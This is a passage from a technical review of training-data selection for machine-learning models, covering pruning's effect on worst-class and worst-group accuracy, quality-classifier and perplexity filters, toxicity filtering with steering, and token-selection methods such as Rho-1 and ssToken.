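Light pruning does not always help. In the DRoP study, using GraNd to keep 80% of the data raised worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about three points but lowered it on TinyImageNet by two. Sorscher and colleagues also kept 80% of ImageNet and found that accuracy fell very slightly in the classes that were already hardest.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Checking only class labels can miss losses within a class. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of waterbird training images have water in the background, and 95% of landbird training images have land. A pruning method could therefore remove every image of a waterbird on land and reduce the number of waterbird images by only 5%. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such losses in ten datasets whose groups were known.

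The tests kept the classes balanced and measured accuracy on the group where it was lowest, such as waterbirds on land. When 40% of the Waterbirds dataset was kept, worst-group accuracy was 74.6% for the hardest images (those with the highest EL2N scores), 58.2% for a random selection and 30.2% for the easiest images. Easy images mostly have the usual background, so keeping only those removes the images with unusual backgrounds. Across the ten datasets, keeping the hardest examples did better than random selection on six, equally well on one and worse on three, including both text datasets. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, worst-group accuracy was 63.0% for the hardest examples and 77.4% for a random selection.

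Selecting the hardest images also failed on Waterbirds when less than about 10% of the data remained, even though those selections had the most balanced groups. Dharmasiri and colleagues then used the group labels to keep equal numbers of images from each group. On Waterbirds and a dataset of cars, choosing the hardest images within each group gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than choosing at random did. This supports the DRoP study's main conclusion, with groups in place of classes.

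An independent test of DRoP had mixed results. *RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) tested it on six datasets under its earlier name, MetriQ, and compared it with a method that draws a new random tenth of the data every epoch, so that no image is permanently excluded. The table gives worst-class accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | All data | Quotas, 50% kept | Quotas, 10% kept | New random 10% each epoch |
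|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1 | 90.5 | 71.3 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 11.0 | 35.3 |
| ImageNet | 20.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.3 |
| Waterbirds | 90.3 | 89.2 | 79.1 | 89.0 |
| CelebA | 90.1 | 91.7 | 89.4 | 84.3 |
| iNaturalist | 69.7 | 66.0 | 65.1 | 0.7 |

Half the data, selected with quotas, gave better results than the full dataset only on CelebA, a face dataset in which one class is much larger than the other. Hassan and colleagues did not reproduce the original study's gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but they used a different network that was already more accurate on the worst class. Quotas helped most on iNaturalist, whose classes range from 381 to 196,613 images. With random selection, a tenth of the data contains only about 38 images of the smallest class, and worst-class accuracy fell almost to zero. Results on such unbalanced data also depend on which average a study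 reports. *Exploring 3D Dataset Pruning* (2026) found that the selection of three-dimensional objects that gives the best overall accuracy may not give the best mean accuracy across classes.

DRoP's zeros on ImageNet are surprising because the method is meant to protect the worst class. The quota formula may be one cause. If the first network classifies every validation image of a class correctly, 1 − rₖ is zero and DRoP keeps none of that class. But the other two methods that fixed their selection before training also scored zero, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

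Hassan and colleagues' own method, RCAP, sets class quotas and selects images again each epoch, so it can revise its choices during training, unlike a filter that runs once beforehand. It sets each class's quota in proportion to the square root of the class's share of the pool times its total loss, then draws images at random, with higher-loss images more likely to be chosen. With a tenth of the data per epoch, worst-class accuracy was 48.3% on CIFAR-100 and 68.5% on iNaturalist.

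### Scores from another network

A few experiments used one network to select data for another. Paul et al. found that EL2N scores computed with one architecture could be used to select data for a different one. A study by He et al. used the Swin-T network to remove 25% of ImageNet, then trained two other networks of similar size on the rest. Compared with training on all the data, average accuracy across all classes fell by 0.1 percentage points for one network and 0.4 for the other.

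Another result from the DRoP study suggests how a smaller scoring network could make such losses worse. On the full CIFAR-100 dataset, a network with 125 million parameters was 4 points more accurate on average than VGG-19, which has 20 million, but almost 10 points more accurate on its worst class. The larger network could learn more from the hardest classes, which Dynamic Uncertainty pruned most heavily when VGG-19 scored the data. A direct test would be to prune the data with VGG-19's scores, train the larger network on the rest, and report its accuracy for every class.

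## Training runs with document quality filters

Web text has no class labels to count, so researchers must measure the harm a document filter does by training a language model on the retained text and testing it. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* did this for quality classifiers. Stricter filters generally raised benchmark scores, but they often made the model worse at predicting the trusted text used as the classifier's standard of quality.

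### What a cutoff on the score keeps

A quality classifier estimates the chance that a document came from the trusted set rather than the web. Let T(x) be the probability of document x in the trusted text and W(x) its probability in the web text. If the classifier learns from equal numbers of each and separates them as well as possible, its score is

s(x) = T(x) / (T(x) + W(x)) = r(x) / (1 + r(x)), where r(x) = T(x) / W(x).

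The score rises with r, so ranking documents by score puts them in the same order as ranking them by this ratio. Text that is equally common in both sets gets a score of 0.5, however good it is.

Developers then keep every document whose ratio is at least some cutoff τ. If a share Z of the web text passes, the retained distribution is

K(x) = W(x) / Z = T(x) / (Z · r(x)) when r(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

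According to the first expression, the retained data are a subset of the web in which documents keep their relative proportions. The second expression gives the makeup of the retained data relative to the trusted set. Text below the cutoff is missing, and above it, the higher a document's ratio, the smaller its share of the retained data relative to its share of the trusted set.

Importance sampling uses the same ratio, r, but keeps each document with a probability proportional to it, so that the sample matches the trusted set. The table compares the two methods on an invented pool, and each keeps 10% of it.

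| Kind of text | Share of web | Share of trusted set | Ratio | Share after cutoff | Share after importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked answers | 2% | 20% | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| Encyclopaedia articles | 8% | 40% | 5 | 80% | 40% |
| News | 30% | 30% | 1 | 0% | 30% |
| Casual discussion | 60% | 10% | 1/6 | 0% | 10% |

News and discussion make up 40% of the trusted set, but no documents of either type pass the cutoff, so the overlap condition fails. Importance sampling keeps all the worked answers, half of the encyclopaedia articles, a tenth of the news and one in sixty discussions.

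### Benchmark scores and loss on trusted text

The experiments drew on RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens. A small network called sBert converted each document into 384 numbers, and a logistic regression used those numbers to separate trusted documents from web documents. The researchers tried several trusted sets, including OpenOrca (3 million instructions with answers), KnowledgePile (a million knowledge-rich documents), openwebmath (mathematical web pages) and the questions of ARC-Easy, a school science test. For each set, they trained models with 350 million parameters at a range of filter cutoffs, always leaving enough text that no document had to be repeated.

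Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter became stricter, but it eventually fell when openwebmath was the trusted set, probably because the retained text had become too specialised. Accuracy was highest when ARC-Easy itself was the trusted set.

By contrast, the loss on the trusted text was U-shaped for every trusted set except ARC-Easy, falling at first as the filter tightened and then rising. When the trusted set was OpenOrca or KnowledgePile, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text did.

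A model that reproduced its training distribution perfectly would have an average loss on the trusted set of

H(T) + Σ T(x) log(T(x) / K(x)).

The first term is the entropy of the trusted text, which no filter can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the retained distribution covers the trusted one. This divergence is infinite if the filter removes anything that occurs in the trusted set, as the cutoff in the table does. A real model gives unfamiliar text a low probability instead of zero, so its loss rises but stays finite.

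The researchers ran the classifier on KnowledgePile's own documents and divided them into tenths by score to find out which trusted text the models had stopped predicting well. As the filter tightened, the loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring tenth but rose sharply on the lowest-scoring tenth. Low-scoring trusted documents resemble ordinary web pages, and a strict filter removes most pages like them. Averaging the loss over the ten groups gives the U-shaped curve.

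The researchers argue that this loss is useful, because trusted documents that resemble the web are likely to be the worse ones. To test this, they continued training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on KnowledgePile, using the same number of tokens from either the top tenth or the whole set. Only training on the top tenth improved the model's ARC-Easy score. This is good evidence that the top tenth is closer to school science questions, but it does not establish that the other documents were poor, because a science test would not measure the loss of skills learned from them.

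### Filtering compared with importance sampling

The study's importance sampling method, CRISP, divides the web text into clusters of similar documents and samples each cluster according to how common it is in the trusted set. With OpenOrca as the trusted set, CRISP produced models that predicted OpenOrca well, but the classifier's cutoff gave better accuracy on ARC-Easy. When ARC-Easy was the trusted set, matching it closely also improved accuracy on it. Matching the trusted set therefore seems to work best when that set is the actual target, while a cutoff can work better when the set only approximates the target.

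Another experiment tested whether developers should train on trusted text directly if they had enough of it. The researchers used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web text and treated that as a large trusted set. They trained a second classifier to recognise it, then kept the 1% of documents that this classifier scored highest. A model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the trusted set. However, the trusted set was itself filtered web text, so the experiment compared a lenient filter with a much stricter one. It does not show that filtered web pages are better than text people chose or wrote with care.

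The study also proposes a test of whether a score measures quality in general. Dataset A counts as better than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B at least as well as a model trained on B does. This would be impossible with perfect training, but in practice clean text can be easier to learn from. Artificially damaged text mostly passed the test. When the researchers shuffled the tokens in some documents, models trained on data with fewer shuffled documents usually predicted the more damaged data better. Bands of web text ranked by the OpenOrca classifier failed. Models trained on middle bands predicted the top 5% of documents better than models trained on that top 5%, possibly because the middle bands were more varied.

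### What classifiers learn in place of quality

OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web documents, and the classifier learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca examples was not enough to remove this bias, which disappeared only when the researchers also chose shorter web documents for the comparison. The KnowledgePile classifier had no such preference, so the fault came from pairing OpenOrca with RedPajama.

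Formatting may be another such feature. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic documents and used it to filter French web pages. Its ranking of the pages correlated at 0.88 with that of a classifier trained on French. One-billion-parameter models averaged 41.5% on eight French benchmarks after training on the Nordic classifier's selection, 40.9% with the French classifier's and 39.5% with no filter. Good writing may have recognisable features in every language, but Turki and colleagues note that the trusted sets also share Wikipedia markup and instruction templates, and the classifiers may have learned those.

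The averages also don't show the drop in accuracy on HellaSwag, the sentence-completion test, from 48.8% with no filter to 47.5% with the French classifier and 46.7% with the Nordic one.

A developer can also change the ratio by changing the comparison text. Turki and colleagues replaced random web pages with pages that a first classifier had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles. These were mostly fluent but uninformative, so the new classifier had to rely on something other than fluency. With the pages it selected, the French average rose from 40.9% to 41.7%, although changing the random seed alone could move that average by 0.8 points.

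### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter does not need a trusted set. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) trained a 125-million-parameter proxy model on a random part of the pool and used it to score the rest. They kept half of the scored text and trained target models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on it. Because the proxy had learned from the same mixture it scored, its perplexity measured how hard a document was to predict rather than how closely it resembled an approved source.

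Keeping the half of the documents with the lowest perplexity removes garbled text, along with unusual styles and vocabulary. Keeping the half with the highest perplexity removes text that the proxy model predicts well, such as repetitive boilerplate, but also text with rigid conventions. Keeping the middle half removes some text from each extreme.

Ankner and colleagues compared the three rules on the Pile, which draws on 22 sources and is about 16% general web text, and on Dolma, which is 81% web text. The table shows the average scores of the 1-billion-parameter models on 33 question-answering tasks, grouped into five categories. Zero is the score expected from guessing, and 100 is perfect.

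| Text kept | Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.7 | 13.8 |
| Lowest-perplexity half | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| Middle half | 13.5 | 15.4 |
| Highest-perplexity half | 15.6 | 14.5 |

Keeping the lowest-perplexity half was the worst choice for both datasets. For the Pile, the best choice was to keep the text the proxy predicted badly, which the usual perplexity threshold removes. The proxy was useful here because it identified text that was too easy.

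This rule greatly changed the mixture of sources. When a filter keeps half of a pool, no source can more than double its share. The shares of two general web collections in the Pile nearly doubled, so almost all of their text must have survived. The shares of GitHub code, arXiv papers and biomedical papers fell by at least a factor of three, so no more than about a sixth of each survived. A high-perplexity filter can therefore remove most of the technical text in a collection without anyone having judged it to be bad.

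Losing code and scientific papers may have hurt the larger target models at symbolic problem solving, which covers arithmetic, logic and algorithms. With the filtered Pile, the 3-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 18.6 to 20.7, but its symbolic score fell from 4.9 to 2.9. With the middle half of Dolma, the average rose from 19.2 to 19.8 and the symbolic score fell from 4.4 to 3.3. Ankner and colleagues did not test whether the lost documents caused these falls. The evidence is suggestive at best, because all the symbolic scores are close to chance and the 1-billion-parameter models showed much smaller drops.

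Filtering also made the 1-billion-parameter models worse at predicting held-out text from the original pool, raising perplexity from 7.8 to 8.5 on the Pile and from 13.5 to 14.3 on Dolma. Ankner and colleagues conclude that developers should judge filters by benchmarks, because a model trained on filtered data is a biased estimator of the original distribution. That is reasonable if the benchmarks cover everything the developer wants. If they don't, the higher perplexity matters, and a developer could break it down by source to find which text the model has become worse at predicting.

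All the proxies in this study had 125 million parameters, so the results show that a small proxy can be useful but leave open whether a larger one would be better. An earlier study, *When Less is More* (2023), compared proxies with 124 million to 52 billion parameters. Pruning with the largest proxy produced a target model whose perplexity was 2.2% better than the best result with the smallest. Larger proxies also made stricter filtering worthwhile. With the 13- and 52-billion-parameter proxies, keeping the middle 30% or 50% of the data worked better than keeping the middle 70%.

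### How the best cutoff depends on compute

A stricter filter leaves less data, so a model trains on the same examples more often. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini et al., 2024) studied this with CLIP models and a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. A popular filter based on similarity scores from an existing CLIP model kept about 10% of the pairs.

After training on 128 million samples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data had an average accuracy across 18 tasks 7.5 points higher than the model trained on the whole pool. The advantage shrank with longer training. Beyond about 450 million samples, when the model had seen each filtered pair roughly 35 times, the unfiltered pool was better. The same thing happened with other cutoffs. Keeping the top 10 to 20% was best for the shortest runs, and the top 40% for the longest.

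Goyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a model in which error falls with the number of samples n as a·nᵇ + d, where b is negative. The further b is from zero, the more useful the data. Repetition weakens b, so that on a sample's (k + 1)th viewing it is

b · (1/2)^(k/H),

where H is the number of repeats that halves it. Suppose b is −0.2 for the best data and −0.1 for ordinary data, and H is 3. By its fourth viewing, one of the best samples is worth no more than a new ordinary sample, so a developer with computing time left should loosen the filter.

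CLIP training normally repeats data far more than language-model training does, and Goyal and colleagues note that the crossover could come much later with a larger pool. But Ankner and colleagues found a similar limit for text. Their filters helped as long as training required no more than two passes over the original data, equivalent to four passes over the retained half. When text was plentiful, training on five times as much reduced the benefit of filtering from 1.5 to 0.8 points on Dolma and from 1.9 to 1.7 on the Pile.

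In the study by Turki and colleagues, the best cutoff also varied by language. Arabic had less text, so strict filters required a lot of repetition. Keeping 56% of the Arabic text gave an average score of 37.6%, compared with 37.1% for 20% repeated five times and 37.0% for 10% repeated ten times. In French, loosening the filter from 10% to 15% raised the average from 40.6% to 42.1%. No French token appeared more than twice, so reduced repetition is unlikely to fully explain the gain. The stricter cutoff had probably discarded useful text.

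The experiments in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* showed no clear trend in the best cutoff. They avoided repeating data, so they do not contradict the CLIP results. They do disagree with studies that found larger language models benefit from looser filters for reasons other than repetition. The paper attributes one such disagreement to the other study's reliance on extrapolation.

### Quality scores that did not help

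Even a strong model's quality ratings can be useless for filtering. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar et al., 2025) assembled 24 million training examples for models that answer questions about images. Two 32-billion-parameter models rated each exchange from 1 to 5 on four criteria: formatting, relevance of the answer, how much the question depended on the image, and how well the image matched the question. The researchers then trained 460-million-parameter models on data filtered at different minimum ratings.

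Filtering by these ratings generally did not improve average performance over 11 benchmarks. When the researchers required a minimum rating on all four criteria, training on the full dataset again gave the best results. Weak judges cannot explain this, since the judges were about 70 times larger than the model being trained.

The distribution of ratings suggests other explanations. On formatting, 97.2% of exchanges scored 4 or 5, so there was little bad formatting to remove. The two criteria about the image were inversely correlated, because many questions that depend heavily on an image, such as requests for a caption, are too general to match it closely. Requiring high ratings on both would remove these questions along with any bad examples. Mathematics tended to score lower on all four criteria, so a combined threshold would also remove a disproportionate share of it.

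Wiedmann and colleagues limit their conclusion to these ratings and cite other studies in which more targeted selection helped. Their pool was also unusual because it combined 185 existing datasets that the team had already cleaned, whereas most of the gain from filtering raw web text may come from removing obvious rubbish.

### Toxic text as a test of lost behaviour

Toxicity filters show more clearly what a model loses, because researchers know which behaviour the removed text contains and can test for it directly. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of the Pile and C4. They scored toxicity with Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from online forums, and removed documents that scored above various thresholds.

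Models trained without the toxic documents generated less toxic text, but they were worse at recognising toxic text and at answering questions in most subject areas. A separate quality filter improved performance on the tested tasks, even though it left less training data, but it also made the models generate more toxic text. One reason may be that documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than those with low toxicity scores. Books were the most toxic source and also a source of high-quality text.

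Longpre and colleagues measured how well models recognise toxic text and how often they produce it, but not how easily a developer can steer a model away from it. To test this, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. The 4chan posts made up between 0 and 25% of each model's training data.

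If a network represents concepts as directions and has more concepts than dimensions, some of those directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as the largest value of |v · v′|, where v and v′ are unit vectors in the directions of that concept and any other concept. When this value is close to 1, changing one concept also changes another. They trained a tiny transformer with four dimensions on sequences with 12 features and varied how often some of the features appeared. The rare features were highly entangled, and they became less so as their share of the data grew. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has seen little toxic text will be hard to steer without damaging other abilities.

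Results from the larger models gave some support for this. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a small component of the network. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan posts than in the one trained on C4 alone. But more of its heads reached high accuracy, and those are the heads that matter for steering. Steering shifts the activity of the 30 selected heads away from the toxic direction while the model generates text.

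The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with one trained on data containing 10% 4chan posts. The first two columns of results give the toxicity of generated text, from 0 to 100, on two sets of prompts. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages the model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

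| Training data and method | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| C4, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

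Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it was less toxic on both sets of prompts, at almost the same loss. The advantage was less consistent under heavier steering, which did more damage to the 4chan model at each setting. At a similar loss, the 4chan model with medium steering was much less toxic than the C4 model with strong steering on ToxiGen, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. A simple instruction to avoid toxic content also worked better on the 4chan model. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, benefited much less from the 4chan data than DPO did. Its ToxiGen score was 37.6 with the 4chan data and 39.3 without it.

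Li and colleagues also used an automated attack to search for prompts that would make the models produce harmful answers. Without steering, the attack succeeded against both models at least 80% of the time. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the C4 model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. The test used only 200 prompts, so this 7.5-point difference between the models could easily be chance.

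Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan posts made up 10% of the training data. It rose at higher proportions but stayed below that of the C4 model. The best proportion probably depends on model size and the amount of data, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment.

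## Training runs with token selection

Even a good web page contains text that no developer would choose to train on, such as timestamps, menus and garbled symbols. Token selection keeps the page but leaves some of its tokens out of the training loss. The best-known method, Rho-1, ranks tokens by excess loss, which is the target model's loss minus a reference model's loss, so the choice of reference model affects which parts of each page the target model learns to predict.

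### The Rho-1 algorithm

*RHO-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps, the first of which is to train a reference model on a small, carefully chosen dataset. For mathematics, this dataset contained 0.5 billion tokens, some generated by GPT models and some collected by hand.

The reference model then gives every token xᵢ in the much larger training corpus a loss:

L_ref(xᵢ) = −log p_ref(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).

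In the third step, the developer trains the target model on the corpus. For each batch, the developer computes the target model's own loss L(xᵢ) in the same way and ranks the tokens by excess loss,

Δ(xᵢ) = L(xᵢ) − L_ref(xᵢ).

Only the top k% of tokens count. For a batch of N tokens, the training loss is

−(1 / (N · k%)) Σ I(xᵢ) log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

where I(xᵢ) is 1 for a selected token and 0 for any other. The target model still receives the unselected tokens as context but gets no training signal for predicting them. Its losses change during training while the reference losses stay fixed, so the selection changes too.

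Rho-1 uses the same scoring formula as RHO-LOSS, an earlier method for selecting whole examples. RHO-LOSS trains its reference model on a random held-out sample, whereas Rho-1 trains its reference model on text that represents what the developer wants the target model to learn.

### Results on mathematical text

Lin and colleagues continued training two existing models, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. They trained both on 15 billion tokens from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. Rho-1 kept 60% of the tokens for TinyLlama and 70% for Mistral.

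Rho-1 raised the smaller model's average accuracy on nine mathematics and science tests to 38.1%, compared with 21.6% when training on every token. The larger model's accuracy rose from 55.8% to 66.2%. In a further run on 80 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, the smaller model improved by an average of 6.8% on 15 general benchmarks.

The comparison favoured Rho-1, because the models trained on every token did not benefit from the 0.5 billion curated tokens even indirectly. Lin and colleagues also trained the reference model on OpenWebMath itself and selected tokens by that model's loss and uncertainty. The best of 21 settings raised the smaller model's average on six of the tests from 21.5% to 24.8%. With the reference model trained on curated data, the average on the same six tests was 44.1%. The two experiments scored tokens differently, but most of the original gain probably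 came from the curated data.

Later experiments by other researchers were less favourable to Rho-1. In *ESLM*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on general text. Average accuracy on nine tests was 38.5% with both Rho-1 and ordinary training.

*Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) reports a trade-off in fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B for mathematics. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Rho-1 led to a lower score than training on all tokens (14.7% against 16.7%), but it led to a higher average on four general tests (44.9% against 40.8%). Random token selection gave a general average of 45.3%, so Rho-1 may protect general ability simply because it trains on fewer tokens.

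### Tokens whose loss stays high

The idea for Rho-1 came from an analysis of how individual tokens' losses change during ordinary training. Lin and colleagues trained TinyLlama on 15 billion tokens of OpenWebMath and measured its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens after every billion. They fitted a straight line to each token's losses and sorted the tokens into four groups:

| Loss during training | Share of tokens |
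|---|---|
| Fell by more than 0.2 | 26% |
| Changed little and ended at or below average | 51% |
| Changed little and ended above average | 11% |
| Rose by more than 0.2 | 12% |

They suggest that the 11% of tokens whose loss stayed high are probably unpredictable by nature. Some surely are. Most of the tokens they examined with strongly fluctuating losses came from chaotic text such as gibberish, timetables and bibliographic references. But a token that only a more capable model could learn to predict would also keep a high loss. Separating the two kinds would require checking whether the loss on the same tokens also stays high for a much stronger model.

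Excess loss has the same limitation. The table below gives invented figures for three tokens, including the lowest loss a stronger model could reach on each.

| Token | Target model's loss | Reference loss | Excess loss | Stronger model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step in a routine solution | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Step in a difficult proof | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Part of a random serial number | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 5.8 |

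If the cut-off is between 0.2 and 1.5, Rho-1 keeps the routine step and drops the other two. One of those is the proof step, where the model being trained could improve the most. Its loss there could fall by 5.0, which would raise the predicted probability of the correct token from 0.25% to 37%.

The reason is that a high reference loss can have two causes. Let n be the lowest average loss that any model could reach on a token, given the preceding text, and let g be the amount by which the reference model falls short of that. The reference loss is then n + g, and the excess loss is

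Δ = (L − n) − g.

The term in brackets is what the target model could still learn, and the score subtracts the reference model's own shortfall from it. The score is 5.0 − 4.8 = 0.2 for the proof step and 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 for the serial number. No other rule based on these two losses could separate the tokens, because each model has the same loss on both. To tell them apart, the developer would need a better model's predictions or would have to train on the tokens and see which losses fall.

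The reference model can also hold back a target model that has overtaken it. Suppose the target model lowers its loss on the proof step to 4.0 by learning from other text. The excess loss is now −1.8, so the token drops further down the ranking just as the target model starts to learn it.

Because the score depends on the token to be predicted, this is selection on the outcome, and it pulls the target model's predictions towards the reference model's. Suppose one phrase follows an opening 90% of the time and another the remaining 10%, but the reference model gives them probabilities of 97% and 3%. If the developer keeps only tokens with positive excess loss, the target model trains only on whichever phrase it currently rates lower than the reference model does. Its predictions settle at 97% and 3%, regardless of how often the phrases occur. The pull is weaker in Rho-1, which keeps a fixed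 share of tokens, some of which may have negative excess loss.

### Smaller and larger reference models

In Lin and colleagues' main experiments, the reference and target models started from the same base model, so the large gains are little evidence of how well a weaker reference model would select tokens. In one test described in an appendix, a smaller reference model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, selected 10.5 billion of 15 billion tokens for Llama-2-7B. Average accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 43.5% for training on every token.

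The small reference therefore helped slightly, but the gain was less than a tenth of Mistral's gain with a reference of its own size. The target models also differed, so the reference's size may not be the cause. Training Llama-2-7B with references of both sizes would be a cleaner test.

A larger reference model does not reliably select better tokens. In *Token Cleaning*, Pang, Di and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B on 50,000 instructions with responses. One reference model was the same 3-billion-parameter model after training on 10,000 of the examples, and the other was a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the test scores of each reference model and of the target model trained on the tokens it selected using the Rho-1 score.

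| Test | 3B reference | 8B reference | Target with 3B reference | Target with 8B reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56.9 | 68.2 | 57.1 | 57.0 |
| BoolQ | 74.8 | 84.0 | 77.4 | 75.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.6 | 51.8 | 45.4 | 46.1 |
| TyDiQA | 41.2 | 21.6 | 53.6 | 39.4 |

On the first three tests, the 8B reference scored 7 to 11 points higher than the 3B one, but the target model gained on only one of them, by 0.7 points. Pang and colleagues suggest that the larger reference may be no better on text like that in the training pool, despite its higher scores overall. It may also have selected tokens that a 3-billion-parameter model could not learn from so little data. Either explanation would fit Fang and colleagues' finding that a more accurate image model can be a worse filter.

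### Updating the reference model

Pang and colleagues also tried improving the reference model between rounds of token selection. They divided the examples into five parts and trained the first reference on all the tokens in one part. That reference selected tokens from the next part, and they trained it further on those tokens. They repeated this for the remaining parts and used the last reference as the finished model. Its average score over seven tests was 53.0, compared with 51.5 for Rho-1 and 49.9 for training on all tokens.

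The improvement was uneven. Over the four rounds of selection, scores rose from 45.5 to 51.1 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but fell from 57.3 to 56.2 on MMLU. Pang and colleagues call this a Matthew effect, in which the rich get richer and the poor get poorer.

Their explanation uses an upper bound on the model's error. Let η be the share of tokens with the wrong label, whether useless tokens labelled useful or the reverse. If there are M tokens and selection keeps a share r of them, selection improves the bound when it reduces η by at least

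√(2 log(4/δ) / M) · (1/√r − 1),

where δ is a small accepted chance of failure. With δ = 0.05 and r = 0.6, a skill with 10 million tokens of training text needs a reduction of only 0.03 percentage points. A skill with 1,000 tokens needs 2.7 points. A reference model that is poor at a rare skill is unlikely to achieve this, and training on its mistakes makes the next reference worse. The fall in MMLU fits this account, but it is small and could have other causes.

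*BLADE* (2026) also updates the reference model, periodically synchronising it with the model being trained. The paper argues that a fixed reference becomes less able to distinguish useful text as the model being trained improves.

### Methods without a separate reference model

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ssToken*, replace the reference model with an earlier version of the target model. Their retrospective excess loss is

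R(xᵢ) = L_earlier(xᵢ) − L(xᵢ),

so a token scores high if the target model has become better at predicting it. The earlier version is usually the model as it was before fine-tuning.

A second score measures attention from a response token to the instruction, which is how strongly the network draws on the instruction when it processes that token. Qin and colleagues take this score from one of the network's deeper layers because they expect some tokens to matter for the task even if their loss stays high. They rescale the first score to between 0 and 1 within each example, then average it with the second.

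The table shows average scores on ten benchmarks after fine-tuning on 50,000 examples. Each selection method kept 60% of the response tokens, or 80% for the largest model.

| Target model | All tokens | Random | Rho-1 | ssToken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 50.4 | 49.8 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 57.4 | 59.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.7 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 64.5 | 64.6 | 64.8 | 65.8 |

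ssToken had the best average for all four models. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Rho-1 did worse than random selection, so even a reference model trained on a high-quality subset can choose badly.

Retrospective excess loss avoids the reference model's limits, but it is limited by the target model's own history. If the loss on the difficult proof step has fallen only from 6.1 to 6.0, the token scores 0.1, even if the model could learn it later in training. A token whose loss has fallen from 3.0 to 0.1 scores 2.9, although little remains to learn from it. Qin and colleagues suggest updating the earlier version of the model during long runs, which should lower the scores of tokens the model has already learned. The attention score may help select some hard tokens, but it works only where there is an instruction.

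Keeping more tokens was better for the 14-billion-parameter model. Qin and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn difficult patterns that smaller ones miss, so strict selection would hurt them more. However, random selection also worked best for this model when it kept 80% of tokens, and the smaller models in that comparison came from a different family, so size may not be the reason.

Bal and colleagues' method, ESLM, instead keeps hard tokens. It drops the sequences and then the tokens that the target model already finds easiest, typically 5 to 20% at each stage. It scores tokens by the target model's current loss or by its uncertainty about what comes next. Scoring by loss would probably keep all three tokens in the worked example, including the serial number.

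In the test from scratch, ESLM's two versions averaged 39.4% and 39.0%, compared with 38.5% for ordinary training. The difference is too small to settle which treatment of hard tokens is better. ESLM needed fewer calculations to reach a given loss but took about twice as long (9.9 to 11.7 hours instead of 5.3) because current chips handle such irregular training inefficiently. Bal and colleagues found that Rho-1 took nearly twice as long again.

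A weak model can also help to find tokens that are too hard for it to predict. *LightReasoner* (2025) compares a strong model's predictions with a weak model's to find the tokens where they differ most. In the worked example, the stronger model has a loss of 1.0 on the proof step and the reference model has a loss of 5.8, while both have a loss of 5.8 on the serial number. This comparison separates the two tokens, but it requires a model that can already predict the proof step.

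### Removing medical tokens on purpose

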